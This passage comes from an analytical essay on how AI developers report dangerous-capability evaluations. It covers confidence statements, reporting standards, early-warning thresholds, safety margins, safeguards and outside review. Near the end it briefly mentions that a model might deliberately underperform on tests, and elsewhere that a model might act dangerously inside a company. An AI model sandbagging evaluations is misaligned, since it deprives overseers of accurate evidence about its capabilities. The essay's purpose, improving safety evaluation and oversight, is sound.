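The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm failures for a small model, which could be one failure in 300, rounded down. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral. The audit can't show how common these omissions are, because Singh looked at only one claim per company and preferred documents with counts. The companies may also have given denominators elsewhere.

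Biology reports from spring 2025 had similar gaps. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) chose three of the most detailed reports available, on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored them against a published checklist. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have overturned its conclusion.

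Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 did no better than its predecessor o1 on a virology test, with both scoring 59%, but it had used an easier version with one correct choice per question. When the test's designers later asked both models to pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer relying on the first comparison could have concluded that the new model added no danger, when the easier version was probably too easy to separate the two.

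### What the proposed standards require

The checklist comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Kaur has a 22-field template for developers to fill in once per type of harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes what its member companies do or might do. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*.

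| Proposal | On confidence | On results that would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur | A 95% upper limit, the detection rate on a named positive control, the false-alarm rate, the loss ratio and the prior odds | Developers fix their decision criteria before deciding on release |
| McCaslin and colleagues | A measure of uncertainty and the number of test runs | Developers state what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered this in advance |
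| Frontier Model Forum | Error margins or confidence intervals are optional | Advance registration is optional |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | A confidence interval or similar for every numerical claim | No requirement |

Kaur's template is the only one of the four that would give readers a miss rate. Readers could also use the prior odds and likelihood ratio to work out the developer's degree of belief, or replace the developer's prior with their own. Kaur thinks developers already have all the data the template needs when they finish an evaluation. That seems optimistic for the detection rate, which a developer can't report unless it has run positive controls. Kaur accepts that the false-alarm rate is even harder to estimate.

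The template also has a field for saying that testing can't provide the required confidence. If the developer fears a harm that would occur in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 trials, even 100,000 clean trials couldn't double the odds that the true rate is half the feared rate rather than the full rate. Kaur thinks the developer should then say that null results can't certify the category, and name the other evidence it is relying on.

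McCaslin and colleagues ask for some details the template lacks, including how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. But their standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a clear description of a test that used a useless scaffold.

### The claim rewritten

Our developer first planned to announce: "Our model cannot carry out a cyberattack." A version with the missing parts might read:

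> We believe that a novice using this model with public tools and up to $100 per attempt would complete an attack on an undefended company network in fewer than 3% of attempts. The claim covers the period to 30 June 2027. The model failed all 100 of our attempts, which puts its success rate under these conditions below 3% at a 95% confidence level. Our procedure detected the ability in all ten models we know to have it, but with only ten models tested, it could still miss up to 26% of such models. Overall, we think there is about a 12% chance that this claim is wrong. We will withdraw it if the model succeeds even once when we repeat the test with a newer public scaffold.

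The 3% and the 26% are based on counts, but the 12% is a judgement. About half of the 12% comes from the miss rate, and the rest allows for doubts that ten controls can't resolve, such as whether the practice network resembles real ones. A reader who started at 50% instead of 20% would get 21% from the miss rate alone.

The developer should also name the decision the claim supports, such as offering the model through a website but not publishing its weights. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), similarly recommends stating the uses an evaluation is meant to inform.

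### Treating the threshold as crossed

The rewritten claim lets readers see a problem that the bare one would have hidden. The developer estimates a 12% chance that the model is dangerous, but if wrongly clearing the model is 20 times as bad as needlessly restricting it, the developer can clear it only if that chance is below about 4.8%.

The developer could treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic's policy required until 2026. Suppose there is a 12% chance that the model has the capability, and that wrongly clearing it would do 20 times as much harm as restricting it needlessly. If a needless restriction counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 2.4 units from clearing the model and 0.88 from restricting it. Restricting it is therefore better, even though the restriction will prove needless about seven times in eight.

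Some precautions take away only part of a model's usefulness. As interim measures, Anthropic considered blocking some answers, switching users to a weaker model for one subject, or making its monitoring more sensitive.

A company that keeps restricting harmless models will be tempted to move the threshold. Sometimes it should, because early definitions can be bad, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is correcting a definition or avoiding a restriction. Kaur recommends setting the harm categories and decision criteria in advance. A developer that changes a definition anyway could publish its result under both the old and new versions, so that readers can see whether the change affected the outcome.

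### Acting at an earlier level

A developer can also test for a lesser ability that a model should acquire before the dangerous one, and act when a model has it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would start testing for the full thresholds, and it aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then.

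Lesser abilities are easier to detect. A model might complete our cyberattack in 3% of attempts but reach the second machine on the network in 20%. Testers who make 20 attempts and look only for the stolen file will miss this model 54% of the time, but they will miss it only about 1% of the time if they also count arrivals at the second machine. They will also have more positive controls, since more models can get that far. With a hopeless scaffold, testers would still miss both abilities. Some models that reach the second machine will also never get any further, so counting arrivals will lead the developer to restrict more harmless models.

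Early-warning checkpoints also stop being useful as models improve. AISI has since measured models that can usually complete hacking tasks of about 14 hours, so a checkpoint at two to eight hours probably can no longer show that the best models lack the dangerous capability. The developer then has to test for that capability directly.

### How wide should a safety margin be?

An early-warning level is useful only if the gap between it and the dangerous level is wide enough to cover whatever progress can happen before the next test. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, a model that had just passed a full assessment could gain almost fourfold in effective compute, or six months of other improvements, before it needed another. Anthropic counted the other improvements in calendar time because it could not measure them precisely. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the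 policy could set a limit lower than fourfold.

Weak elicitation also uses up some of the margin. AISI cited elicitation gains worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. If a test missed gains that large, a margin that also allowed for fourfold growth in compute would have to cover a 20- to 80-fold increase, far more than the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic did include headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model after testing, but called these effects very difficult to estimate.

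Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are also a kind of margin. The company sets them below the dangerous level so that a model should trigger an alert before it or a successor becomes dangerous between rounds of testing.

The longer a developer waits between tests, the lower it must set the capability level that triggers action. AISI earlier estimated that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows 2.4-fold in six months. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours, a developer that keeps updating its model and tests it twice a year should act when the model can manage tasks of about eight hours. Testing every three months would raise that threshold to about 13 hours, so the developer would restrict fewer models that are still harmless. Both figures assume steady progress, which is the assumption most likely to fail when a margin matters.

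### Narrowing the claim or the release

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers treat test results as valid for a limited time, because outsiders often find better ways to use a model soon after its release. This would help only a little in our earlier example, where the developer gave a 15% chance that some later improvement would undermine its claim. If a shorter period cut that chance to 3%, the developer's overall doubt would fall only from about 12% to about 10%, since most of the doubt concerns the test itself. An expiry date is also meaningless once the weights are public.

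Limiting access to the model changes the danger as well as the wording of the claim. The Frontier Model Forum mentions sharing a model only with trusted partners or capping how much each person can use it. These limits suit threats from attackers with few resources. They do much less if a state steals the weights or the model itself acts dangerously inside the company. They may also cut off people who defend networks against the same attacks.

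A limited release is useful mainly because it gives the developer time for more testing. A second test might miss 20% of capable models, for reasons unrelated to the first test's misses. If that test found nothing, the developer's 12% probability that the model has the capability would fall below 3%, which is low enough to clear the model at a loss ratio of 20. Watching how people use the model in the meantime can also help, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that this works for harms that grow gradually, not for sudden and severe ones.

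### Resting the case on safeguards

Finally, the developer can argue that people won't be able to misuse the model, instead of arguing that it lacks the ability. If new safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the average loss from release would fall from 2.4 units to 0.24, plus the cost of the safeguards. The developer could then release the model without settling what it can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies install safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result and finish testing during a limited release.

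Safeguards are easier to test than the absence of an ability, because testers can try many harmful requests and see which get through. But attackers adapt, so 90% effectiveness in testing may not last. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and that it would quickly find and fix new ways around its protections. It also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable. According to the policy, these requirements may be impossible to meet if a company publishes the weights or allows unmonitored fine-tuning, since users can then remove the safeguards.

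### Objections to publishing the numbers

Some people will object that "about 12%" looks like a measurement when it is mostly opinion. The developer could give a range instead, such as 5–20%. That whole range is above the 4.8% limit, so the decision is the same wherever the true figure falls within it. If the range were 2–20%, the developer would see that its evidence doesn't settle the question, which the word "unlikely" would have hidden.

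The objection is stronger against confidence intervals. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of a test with 2,400 prompts in which the AI grader disagreed with most human graders about 8% of the time. The comparison between the test result and the threshold left out this disagreement. Sampling error for 2,400 prompts is at most about two percentage points, so an interval based only on sampling error would be narrow but would omit a grading error that may be larger. Developers should report grading errors separately, and readers shouldn't treat the interval as the total uncertainty.

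Publishing a test and its pass mark also makes both easier to game. A developer can train its model on similar questions, or pick a test its model happens to fail. Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some tests secret. Registering the plan in advance would prevent a developer from choosing its criteria after seeing the results, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in a new experiment only while running it. Developers should therefore still register a plan but be allowed to change it, provided they publish the original plan with a dated explanation of each change.

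The most serious worry is that details could help attackers. Naming the scaffold that got furthest into the network, for example, might save an attacker weeks of work. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes that companies publish their main findings and the limits of their studies, share full threat models and detailed methods within trusted networks, and keep specific weaknesses private. How widely information is shared can change with the result. This is sensible for safety, but the public may hear least about the most alarming results.

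McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show sensitive details to an outside body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let authors make a strong but qualified claim if a confidential panel had examined the evidence. If no outsider could examine the evidence even in confidence, authors could mention the result as background but not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold.

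This rule could penalise a developer whose most realistic biological test is also its most secret, but it seems right for claims that justify a release, because some government institutes can already handle sensitive material. Most of the figures in our rewritten claim, such as 100 attempts and ten controls, would help an attacker very little.

### What outside reviewers can check

Anyone can check the arithmetic once a developer publishes its counts. Readers can also compare the claim with the test and object if, for instance, the claim covers attackers with specialist scaffolds but the testers had only a command line and common tools. They can see whether the definition of the threshold has changed and whether an event has met the stated condition for withdrawal.

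Reviewers with confidential access can check transcripts for refusals and broken tools, rescore a sample of attempts, and confirm that the positive controls had the ability. If they can also use the model, they can try their own elicitation. SecureBio, an independent organisation that assesses models for biological risks before release, has published some of its findings separately from the developers. Separate publication matters because a developer could otherwise leave out an unwelcome review.

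Vishwarupe and colleagues allow 40 to 60 hours to review each paper, shared among five to seven people, and would start with at most five papers per conference. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro took roughly ten times as long. A short review may be enough for one test result, but probably not for a complete safety case.

Even with full access, reviewers can't confirm that nobody will invent a better scaffold or that a model didn't deliberately underperform. They also can't verify a loss ratio, because it expresses how bad the company thinks each mistake would be. They can only report whether the company chose the ratio before seeing the results, and whether the people who would bear the losses had any say in it.
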